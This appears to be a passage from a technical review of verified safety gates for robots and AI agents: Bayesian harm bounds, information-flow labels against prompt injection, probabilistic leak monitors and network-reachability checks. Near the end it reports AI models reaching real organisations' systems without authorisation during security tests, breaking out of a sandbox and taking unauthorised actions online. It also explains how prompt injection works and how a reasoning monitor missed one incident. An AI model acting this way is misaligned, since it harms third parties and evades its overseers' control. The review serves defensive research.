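All the filters so far check actions that another policy proposes. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) builds the safety check into the planner. The planner calculates a tube around each planned path of latent vectors, and this tube should contain the real vector at every step. The tube is a reachable set like those that verifiers compute for ACAS Xu, but it is based on a learned model and a statistical error bound. The planner accepts a path only if the whole tube stays within vectors that a classifier labels safe and that resemble the training data.

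Conformal calibration supplies the error bound. The planner allows a δ/T chance of leaving the tube at each step, so the total chance over T steps is at most δ. For 15 steps and δ = 10 per cent, each step gets 0.67 per cent, which requires at least 149 recorded prediction errors. The planner also calculates how the robot should correct its course after an error, which keeps the tube from growing too quickly.

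The table shows how often the robot stayed safe in two simulated tasks, with about 35 runs per method. In one, two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, and in the other, an arm had to keep a cube below a certain height.

| Method | Rope | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100% | 94% |
| Same planner without tubes | 69–78% | 25–31% |
| Filter by Nakamura and colleagues | 37% | 0% |

The tubes made the planner more cautious but only slightly reduced how often it reached the goal in the rope runs, from 92 to 89 per cent.

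The theorem assumes that the errors at each step are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which may not hold because the planner chooses where the robot goes. Nath and colleagues try to make the assumption plausible by collecting calibration data from varied starts and goals and by keeping the tube in regions covered by the data. The theorem also assumes that the error bounds along the planned path cover the errors on the path the robot takes. The tubes are computed from a linear approximation of the learned model, with no separate allowance for the approximation's error.

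Even if all this holds, the theorem guarantees only that the latent vectors stay in the tube. A vector in the tube can still correspond to a rope that fails to clear the obstacle if the classifier, which has its own calibration, is wrong, or if the encoder drops information the classifier needs.

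## A Bayesian upper bound on the probability of harm

The robot filters in the last section widen the forecast of a single learned model. If that model is wrong about how the world works, even a wide forecast can leave out what actually happens. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gate that keeps many rival models, called theories, and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives that action a high probability of harm.

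They compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails when that member is in the minority. But the highest risk any member predicts is never lower than the correct member's prediction, so acting on the highest figure is safe. Real theories are not equally credible, so the gate weights them by the evidence and drops those that have become too implausible.

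This gate therefore over-approximates the set of possible theories instead of the set of possible states. Its set of theories must contain the true one, just as a shield's set of predicted states must contain the real next state. Planners that assume the worst probabilities within given ranges also consider a set of candidate models, but those models all share one list of states.

### Why the true theory stays plausible

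Write τ for a theory and D for the data so far. The prior P(τ) is the weight that τ has before any data, and P(D | τ) is the probability that τ gave to the data. Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior weight:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′),

where the sum runs over all theories τ′. H is the event that harm occurs, and x is the proposed action together with its situation. P(H | x, τ, D) is the probability of harm according to τ. The gate has to bound this probability for the true theory, τ*, without being told which theory that is.

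The easier case is independent data, in which every observation comes from the same fixed distribution. Each observation then shifts weight towards the truth on average. If a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a 60 per cent chance, 100 flips typically favour the truth by a factor of about 8, and 500 flips by a factor of about 27,000. In the long run, the posterior weight of τ* approaches 1. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product P(τ | D) · P(H | x, τ, D), which makes it both plausible and alarming. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data,

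P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D).

Once τ* has the largest weight, another theory can have a larger product only if it assigns a higher probability to harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

An agent's data are not independent, because its actions influence what it observes next. Two theories may agree about everything the agent ever sees, so the truth need not win. It is still unlikely to lose badly, because the true theory rarely produces data that count heavily against it. More precisely, the inverse weight 1/P(τ* | D) does not rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, where δ is the chance of error we accept. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

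P(τ* | D) ≥ δ · P(τ*)

at every step. If the true theory has a prior of 1/3 and δ is 5 per cent, its weight probably never falls below 1.7 per cent. No better limit holds in general. Suppose a rival predicts with certainty an event to which the truth gives a 5 per cent chance. If the event happens and the two theories agree about everything afterwards, the truth never regains the lost weight.

This limit tells the gate which theories it can drop. Rank the theories by posterior weight. A theory belongs to the plausible set I(α) if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

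P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ the largest P(H | x, τ, D) among the theories τ in I(α),

at every step and for every action. The error probability δ covers the whole run, whereas the conformal limits on robot filters applied to each hazard separately. But the theorem bounds only the risk of each action, and 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each still carry a 93 per cent chance of harm.

### Three theories about a valve

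An operator wants to run one more pumping step, and the gate refuses anything with a risk above 10 per cent. Three theories about the inlet valve began with equal priors of 1/3. The data so far have produced these weights:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of overflow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve works | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The valve is worn | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| The valve sticks open | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

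The products add up to the average risk, 2.3 per cent, so a gate that uses the average allows the step. For the cautious gate to give 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 1.67 per cent. The sticking-valve theory has 2 per cent of the weight, so it stays in the plausible set. The bound is therefore 90 per cent, and the gate refuses the step. The rule for independent data picks the same theory, because it has the largest product. The paper also gives a cruder bound, the largest product divided by δ · P(τ*), which is useless here because it comes to 108 per cent.

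One unlikely theory has blocked a step whose true risk is 0.1 per cent if the valve works. The averaging gate has allowed the same step, which will probably flood the room if the valve sticks. Raising α to 5 per cent would drop the third theory and allow the step, but the guarantee would then hold with less than 85 per cent confidence.

More evidence is a better remedy. The refusal blocks the pumping step, which would have supplied evidence, but a technician can still inspect the valve. Suppose the inspection would miss a sticking valve one time in ten. If it finds nothing wrong, the third theory's weight falls to 0.2 per cent, the bound drops to 5 per cent, and the gate allows the step.

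Evidence cannot rule out a theory that matches the truth on everything observed so far and differs only about the next action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They list limiting this overcaution as their first open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

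### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their gates on a ten-armed bandit, a set of ten slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of counted features marked "yes", and each payout adds random noise. Each possible list is a theory, and there are only 1,024 of them, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

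If a payout exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The best-paying arms are therefore the most dangerous, which simulates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the gate blocks every arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards but chooses with some randomness.

The researchers varied the risk limit and averaged the results over 10,000 episodes. For comparison, they included a "cheating" gate that used the true probability of harm.

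| Gate | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | almost none with a strict limit, many with a limit of 10% | generally higher than with averaging at looser limits |
| Averaging over theories | none with a strict limit, frequent with looser ones | generally below the cheating gate at looser limits |
| Cautious, α near 0 | few | low, because it refused almost every arm |
| Cautious, α near 1 | frequent | higher at first, then reduced by early explosions |

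With intermediate values of α, the cautious gate performed much like the averaging gate, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the opposite. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions this experiment violates, was about as restrictive as the cautious gate with a small α.

The theorem covers only the most restrictive settings. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires α below 0.00005, and for any α above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test with randomly chosen arms, the bound held much more often than the theorem required when α was large. But that overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, the bound usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

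The experiment's design also favours the averaging gate. The experimenters drew each hidden list from the uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the average risk is correct over many episodes. Developers of a real gate could not count on such a match, and caution should help most when the prior is misleading.

### Putting enough weight on the truth

If no theory in the class includes forklifts, the most cautious theory will not predict a collision with one. In the paper's counterexample, a coin is fair but the gate has only two theories of it, both biased, for example a 60 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of heads. The posterior swings between them for ever, and each false theory repeatedly comes close to certainty.

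The usual reply is to make the class of models very broad. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, allow any causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, and give shorter descriptions exponentially more prior weight. They argue that this class would include every known scientific model.

A broad class of theories is more likely to include the truth, but it leaves less prior weight for each theory. If each extra bit of description halves the weight, a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and 95 per cent confidence requires α below about 4 × 10⁻³². Evidence can overcome such small numbers when theories make different predictions. In the coin example, about 3,500 flips would typically cut the rival's weight relative to the truth by that factor. But the plausible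 set would still contain a vast number of theories that differ from the truth only in what they predict for actions nobody has tried. Nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, so α is also partly a guess. The 2024 paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

### Computing the posterior and defining harm

A computer can list all 1,024 theories of a bandit, but there are too many theories of the world to list. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior, so that the slow calculation happens before the gate is in use. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data. More computing power could therefore make the gate safer, but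 a developer cannot tell from this how large the error is today.

The gate must also find the plausible theory that gives the highest risk before the agent can act, and approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. If the search misses the theory that the valve sticks, the gate's risk estimate will be 5 per cent instead of 90. A capable agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The 2024 paper lists both the search and the estimation errors as open problems.

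Each theory also needs its own account of harm. Theories can interpret a written safety specification differently, and the gate can act on the most worrying plausible interpretation, so the developer doesn't have to write a formal rule. But something still has to connect the data to harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work.

This approach can go wrong when an agent tampers with the sensor that records harm. Suppose H means that harm occurred under one theory, and that the sensor recorded harm under another. As long as the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the agent disables the sensor, later data favour the second theory. Before that happens, the plausible set very probably contains both theories if α is small enough. The gate can therefore refuse the first attempt to disable the sensor, provided that tampering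 counts as harm under the first theory.

### LawZero's predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. Bengio later launched the nonprofit LawZero to build it, and Booth (2025) reported the launch that June in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them.

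*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero's formal safety case, gives the most detailed account of a guardrail. Its predictor, Q, estimates posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards Q for the effects of its answers. The guardrail withholds an output if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ c,

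where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) and c is a threshold with a margin for estimation error.

Q approximates an average over theories, so this rule is closer to the averaging gate in the bandit experiment than to a search for the most alarming plausible theory. It can still be strict because it compares the two options. If another step raises the tank's risk of overflow from 0.1 per cent to an average of 2.3 per cent, the odds rise about 23-fold, and a threshold set at a tenfold rise would block the step. The same threshold would allow an action that raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent, because the odds rise only 1.5-fold.

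The paper's main theorem addresses the danger that training produces a predictor that systematically hides harm. It says that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small. For example, to harm 100 people using a mental-health chatbot, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability of making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nobody can calculate C or R directly, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. A system with a hidden goal would make related errors, so the argument depends on training not favouring such systems.

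The theorem measures safety against the ideal posterior, not the real world. It does not establish whether the data contain enough information to reveal a hazard, or whether many acceptable outputs add up to an unacceptable risk. The model class must still contain a correct model. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the safety case also does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. The cautious bound of 2024, by contrast, was meant to catch honest mistakes about unfamiliar actions.

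The safety case proposes experiments but reports none. For the process of labelling claims and facts, it gives only a list of requirements. LawZero has received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). On its website, LawZero describes Scientist AI as under development.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would run an untrusted agent if its guard has to be equally intelligent. One possible answer is that a predictor does not act by itself. LawZero is now working on agents built on its predictor, and those agents would need a separate safety argument.

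## Risk bounds on the tool calls of software agents

A software agent is a language model that works through tools, which are programs that read email, copy files or transfer money. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. A gate can therefore check the request before the software acts on it. A predictor that estimates the harm of any action in ordinary language would need knowledge of almost everything, but a gate can check something narrower, such as whether a confidential file is about to leave the company.

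### Checking each call before it runs

Security engineers call this kind of gate a reference monitor, a term that goes back to a US Air Force report of 1972. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe how it works for agents. When the agent requests a tool call t in state s, the monitor holds the call and computes the state that would follow,

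s′ = Δ(s, t).

If the policy allows s′, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the call, discards s′ and notifies the agent, which can then try something else.

The function Δ is a small, hand-written world model that tracks only what the policy needs, such as which files may contain secrets. It looks one step ahead, whereas a shield checks that a safe action will always remain. One step is enough when a refusal leaves everything as it was. Refusing to send an email usually does no harm, but a refusal halfway through a database update might cause harm, and the policy would have to allow for that.

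### Labels for secret and untrusted data

Agents read text written by strangers, and some of it contains instructions for the agent, which is called prompt injection. An email might tell the agent to forward the mailbox to an outside address. Filters and training make such attacks less likely to work but cannot rule them out. In the Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore label all the data an agent handles and pass the labels on to anything derived from it.

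A confidentiality label lists who may read something. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and a text that draws on any untrusted data is itself untrusted. The monitor then applies two rules:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, runs only if the decision to make it and all its inputs derive from trusted data.
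- A call that sends data out runs only if every recipient may read them.

In an ordinary program, an analyser can trace which variables contribute to a result. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, whose output comes from billions of learned weights. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the combined label of everything in the model's context, meaning all the instructions, messages and tool results it has received. If I is the set of inputs that influenced the output and C is the whole context, then

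I ⊆ C,

so the label computed from C is at least as strict as the correct one. This is an over-approximation of influence. It cannot miss an input that mattered, but it also counts inputs that did not. Suppose an agent reads a public weather page and its user then asks it to pay the electricity bill. The page is untrusted, so everything the model writes from then on is untrusted too, and the monitor refuses the payment.

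*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that between 12 and 14 per cent of the values that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output.

Even when all the labels are right, the guarantee covers only data that flow directly into a tool call. An observer who sees which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about a secret. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter property that would prevent this, but it would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after the agent has read something secret, so they settled for the weaker guarantee.

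### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested their labels on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 attacks. Across all pairings of tasks and attacks, 152 attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded without the monitor, and none succeeded with it. The researchers had marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the test shows how well labels work when they are placed correctly.

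They also built FIDES, an agent designed to work with labels. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with monitor | FIDES | FIDES with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 64% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 50% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 65% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 64% | 48% |

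FIDES refines the abstraction by keeping untrusted data apart from the rest of the context. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the model calls a second language model, which has no tools, to write the summary into another variable. The first model then sends that variable without reading it. A policy can allow this combination of an untrusted summary and a trusted decision to send it.

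In some tasks, the next step depends on what an email says. For these tasks, the design lets the second model answer a question with only "yes" or "no", and a policy may allow that much untrusted influence. An attacker could still cause a wrong "yes", but could not pass on new instructions. The version in the table did not include this option.

With the monitor on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average. Much of its remaining loss came from hiding data in variables, whose names the model often confused. A stronger model, o1, raised its travel score from 41 to 68 per cent. Better models can recover some of the loss, but other refusals would remain because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Labels record where the file came from, not whether a bill in it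 is genuine.

A monitor can ask a person to approve a tool call instead of refusing it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts these requests. At the same rate of task completion, agents with labels needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer requests than an agent without labels, because only calls that failed a policy check went to a person.

Labels accumulate as an agent works, a problem known as label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents on tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, without running any language models, and measured the share of calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. Dividing the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both reduced that share. But labels still spread when every agent could pass its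 results directly to the agents that needed them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that declassification, the removal of labels from data that no longer need them, is also necessary.

Xu and colleagues automate part of this. Their tool measures how strongly a model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, draws on each input as the model writes. They prove that a model can use an input even when its attention to that input is weak, so the tool cannot be sound. Instead, they calibrate it on labelled examples, as with the conformal filters for robots. The guarantee is therefore statistical and holds only if new runs resemble the examples. In a test with an agent under attack, the tool removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9 per cent of the real influences, against a target of at most 5 per cent. The monitor caught all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

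*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. Some of the facts a monitor relies on are already uncertain. For example, a program that removes names from a document sometimes misses one, and a detector of personal data reports a probability.

### Rules for tools and probabilities for facts

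A monitor that rounds each probability to yes or no discards information. Solko-Breslin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule, taken from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), that blocks calls to outside services if the request depends on a message about a protected subject. In their example, an agent is drafting a press release from two messages. A classifier gives a 45 per cent chance that the first message breaches the rule and a 25 per cent chance that the second does. With a cut-off of 50 per cent for each message, both count as harmless, but the chance that at least one is a breach is 59 per cent if the two are independent and could be as high as 70 per cent if they are not.

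Their monitor keeps the probabilities and combines them only when a file is about to leave. Each tool gets one of five rules:

| Rule | Example | The output is sensitive if |
|---|---|---|
| Propagate | copying a file | the source is sensitive |
| Merge | joining two files | either source is sensitive |
| Declassify | redacting a file | the source is sensitive and the redaction fails |
| Create clean | making an empty file | never |
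| Create tainted | producing secret data | always |

Suppose an employee asks an agent to redact file A, append the result to file B and send everything to an outside supplier. A detector gives a 90 per cent chance that A contains sensitive data and a 20 per cent chance that B does. The redaction tool fails 10 per cent of the time. Write a, b and f for these three events. By the rules, the supplier receives sensitive data if

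(a and f) or b.

If the events are independent, a and f occur together with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the risk of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the three given probabilities don't imply that the events are independent. The redaction tool may fail because of something in A, such as an unusual format for names. The monitor therefore looks for the combination of events that makes a leak most likely while still matching those probabilities. The table shows this combination for 100 cases.

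| Cases | A sensitive | Redaction fails | B sensitive | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 20 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 60 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

A is sensitive in 90 of these cases, B in 20, and the redaction fails in 10, as required. Every failed redaction involves a sensitive file, and no leak has two causes. The risk is then 30 per cent, the highest possible. The risk is lowest, at 20 per cent, when redaction fails only in cases where A is harmless. A company that blocks transfers at a risk of 30 per cent or more would block this one if it used the worst-case calculation, but allow it if it assumed independence.

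The difference can be much larger. Suppose a redaction tool fails 10 per cent of the time and an agent runs it twice on the same sensitive file. Assuming independence gives a 1 per cent chance that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true chance may still be 10 per cent.

The method accepts a range for each input probability, so exact values are not needed. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing a tool on examples with known answers and taking a statistical upper limit on its failure rate. If a redaction tool makes no mistakes in 100 trials, its failure rate is below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They also assume that attackers cannot influence these failures, which is a strong assumption for a tool that reads other people's documents, since an attacker could write a document to confuse it. They suggest using the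 tools only on trusted inputs or making them robust to such attacks, but leave open whether either works.

### Why the faster calculation is still an upper bound

Finding the worst case means solving a linear program with one variable for each combination of true and false facts. The example has six facts, counting the intermediate files, so there are 64 combinations. Thirty facts would give more than a billion, too many to work through before every tool call.

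Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace this with a semidefinite program that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. Its unknowns form a matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ stands for the probability that facts i and j are both true. An additional row and column, numbered 0, hold the probabilities of the single facts. M has 28 different entries for six facts and 496 for thirty.

The tool rules become linear equations in these entries. If file r is the redacted version of A, then

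M₀ᵣ = M_af,

because r is sensitive when A is sensitive and the redaction fails. If m is the result of merging r with B, then

M₀ₘ = M₀ᵣ + M₀b − Mᵣb,

which avoids counting twice the cases in which both sources are sensitive. Rules with more than two inputs can be broken into steps with two.

The entries must also be consistent with one another. For any numbers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, the square of c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … is never negative, so its average, which equals cᵀMc, is not negative either. A matrix M for which cᵀMc is at least 0 for every c is called positive semidefinite. The program searches all such matrices that satisfy the tool rules and the given probabilities, and returns the highest leak probability it finds.

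Every real combination of probabilities produces a matrix that passes these tests and has the same leak probability. The search therefore covers all real cases, and its maximum cannot be lower than the true worst case. It may be higher, because some matrices pass the tests although no real combination produces them. With the inputs 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the semidefinite condition alone would allow M_af to reach 0.18, although two events can never occur together more often than the rarer one, here 0.1. Adding that fact as a constraint would tighten the bound and keep it sound. If R is the exact worst-case risk, R′ the program's answer and τ the highest risk the policy accepts, then R ≤ R′. Any call that passes the test R′ ≤ τ therefore also satisfies R ≤ τ, so the relaxation can cause false alarms but no additional missed violations.

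Engineers can also specify that two facts are independent or tend to occur together. This can lower the bound by ruling out some combinations, but the bound then depends on the engineers being right.

### Results on recorded agent runs

Solko-Breslin and colleagues applied the method to 197 recorded runs from Intercode, in which agents type commands into a terminal, and 377 from ATBench, in which they use various tools. The Intercode runs never sent anything out, so the researchers added a final step that shares the last output.

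In these tests, "security" is the share of violations that the monitor blocks, and "utility" is the share of blocked actions that are violations. A violation is an action whose exact worst-case risk, calculated with the full linear program, exceeds the limit τ. The scores therefore measure how closely each method reproduces the exact calculation, not whether it prevents actual leaks. The table shows two of the six combinations of benchmark and limit.

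| Method | Intercode, limit 20%: utility | Intercode, limit 20%: security | ATBench, limit 80%: utility | ATBench, limit 80%: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier sound tool | 97.9% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Sampling, assuming independence | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 78.7% |
| Separate cut-off for each fact | 98.6% | 71.6% | 94.9% | 96.5% |

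In the other four combinations, the semidefinite program scored 100 per cent on both security and utility. The proof already guarantees perfect security, but the utility score shows that the bounds were tight enough to cause very few false alarms. The program took about 0.2 seconds per run on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, compared with 1 and 7 seconds for Praline.

Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. If there is a 20 per cent chance that two files both contain the same secret, and otherwise neither does, joining them leaves the risk at 20 per cent, but assuming independence gives 36 per cent. In a version of the Intercode test where the researchers declared all input files positively correlated, the sampling method's utility fell to 60.6 per cent at the strictest limit. The semidefinite program, which could use this information, scored 98.2 per cent.

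Utility in this sense does not measure how conservative a monitor is. If a monitor blocks 90 violations and 10 safe actions, its utility is 90 per cent, whether those 10 were the only safe actions or 10 out of 10,000.

Two choices limit how far the results apply to working agents. The researchers generated the detectors' probability ranges and the redaction failure rates at random, so the tests do not show how often a real detector would lead the monitor to block useful work. They also left out every run with more than 12 input facts and rules combined, because the exact answer took too long to compute, and the example with files A and B already has seven. On six larger problems about leaks in cryptographic software, the semidefinite program again matched the reference answers, but it took 1.9 seconds on average, longer than Praline took.

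### Long runs and commands without clear rules

Solko-Breslin and colleagues say the main limitation is the length of a run. When an agent keeps merging files, the worst-case risk can approach 100 per cent even if each file is almost certainly harmless. The table shows this for files that each have a 2 per cent chance of being sensitive.

| Files merged | Worst case | If independent | If all share one secret |
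|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 25 | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 50 | 100% | 64% | 2% |

This is a numerical form of label creep. The exact linear program gives the same worst case, so a faster or tighter solver would not lower the bound. Only information about how the files are related can do that, and someone has to supply it and vouch for its accuracy.

Commands with unclear effects are a more basic difficulty, because they affect the rules on which the bound depends. A simple file copy has an obvious effect on sensitivity, but xargs runs whatever command it receives, so its effect depends on that command. Even Intercode, whose runs are among the simplest of their kind, contains wrapper commands like this, and the researchers modelled them by hand. Real agents also write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance. If the monitor's rule for a tool omits one of the tool's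 effects, an attacker can use that tool to move data without raising the computed risk.

A monitor could treat every unknown script as producing secret data, which would be sound for leaks but would stop many agents from sending their own work. Treating such scripts as harmless would be "soundy", like program analysers that skip difficult features. As future work, Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose modelling scripts automatically as the agent writes them and including the models' uncertainty in the calculation. The uncertainty estimates would have to be reliable.

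*Tether* (2026) deals with mistakes in the policy itself. A user names a starting state and a kind of bad state, such as secret data reaching the agent's context. The tool tries to prove that the policy allows no sequence of actions, however long, from the starting state to a bad state, or finds a sequence that it does allow. This can reveal a badly written rule. But the proof covers actions as the policy describes them, so it cannot show that a script does nothing beyond its description.

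### A simulation with an open internet connection

Rules for tools also rest on assumptions about where the tools run. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Claude developer Anthropic, describes four cases in which such an assumption was false. Models were taking security tests that required them to break into fictional computer systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

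An attack on a fictional machine harms nobody, so a world model that contains only fictional machines predicts no harm from any of these actions. A gate that relied on this model could allow them all even if its reasoning contained no errors. A sound rule would instead treat every machine as real unless it appears on a list of test machines. Developers would have to keep that list accurate, but a missing entry would only interrupt a test.

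The models encountered evidence that the systems were real, but Anthropic found that they tended to disregard or misread it, and judged some of their behaviour reckless. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now wants that configuration verified before every test. It also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of stating that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

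Network-reachability analysis can do part of this verification. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues) presents Tiros, a tool for networks in Amazon's cloud. Tiros combines a snapshot of a customer's configuration with a formal description of how each network component treats traffic, which had more than 240 rules in one version. An automated solver then determines, for example, which machines the public internet can reach. Tiros sends no traffic and considers every path the configuration allows, whereas a test connection tries only one. On 10,000 customer networks, the faster of two solvers typically needed 1.4 seconds. One investment firm uses Tiros to prove, before deploying a new network design, that the design gives an attacker no path for taking data out.

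Tiros, like Astrée, works from a written semantics. For a test environment, it would check whether any path leads from the model's machine to the internet. In the cases Anthropic described, the path was open in the configuration, so a complete analysis would very probably have found it. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), also says that validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

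However, somebody would have had to ask. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, and neither side was aware of it. An analysis also covers only the configuration it receives, so its proof is out of date if an engineer later opens a connection.

Commercial tools have further gaps. AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), the documentation of a similar tool, says that the tool covers only IPv4 (the older of the two internet addressing systems) and only paths within one account and region. It returns a representative selection of findings instead of a complete list. An empty report therefore does not prove isolation. The tool also produces false alarms, because it ignores network firewall rules and may report a path that a firewall blocks.

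Even a complete analysis depends on every component behaving as described. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The configuration could have passed every reachability check, because the flaw let the models do something the configuration did not allow. Finding such flaws requires analysing the isolation software itself.

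Reachability analysis does not help when an agent is given internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute did this with a Claude model for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A gate would have had to judge each action, and it could have made the same mistake as the model. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that blocked actions live caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

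## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

A monitor for tool calls can use a small world model because it only has to track things like which files may contain secrets. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to put the same kind of gate in front of AI systems that could affect almost anything, from power grids to DNA laboratories. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

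### Three components and a gatekeeper

The proposal has three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the version with a gatekeeper, an output reaches the outside world only if the verifier approves it. This check doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI arrived at the output, just as a safety gate on an automated car can check plans from any planner.

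For a state s and an action a, the world model returns a set m(s, a) of probability distributions over what happens next. An ordinary probabilistic model is the special case in which the set contains one distribution. If the set always contains the true distribution, then

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any choice from the sets m(s, a).

The verifier only has to show that the right-hand side is below the limit in the specification, without determining which distribution is correct.

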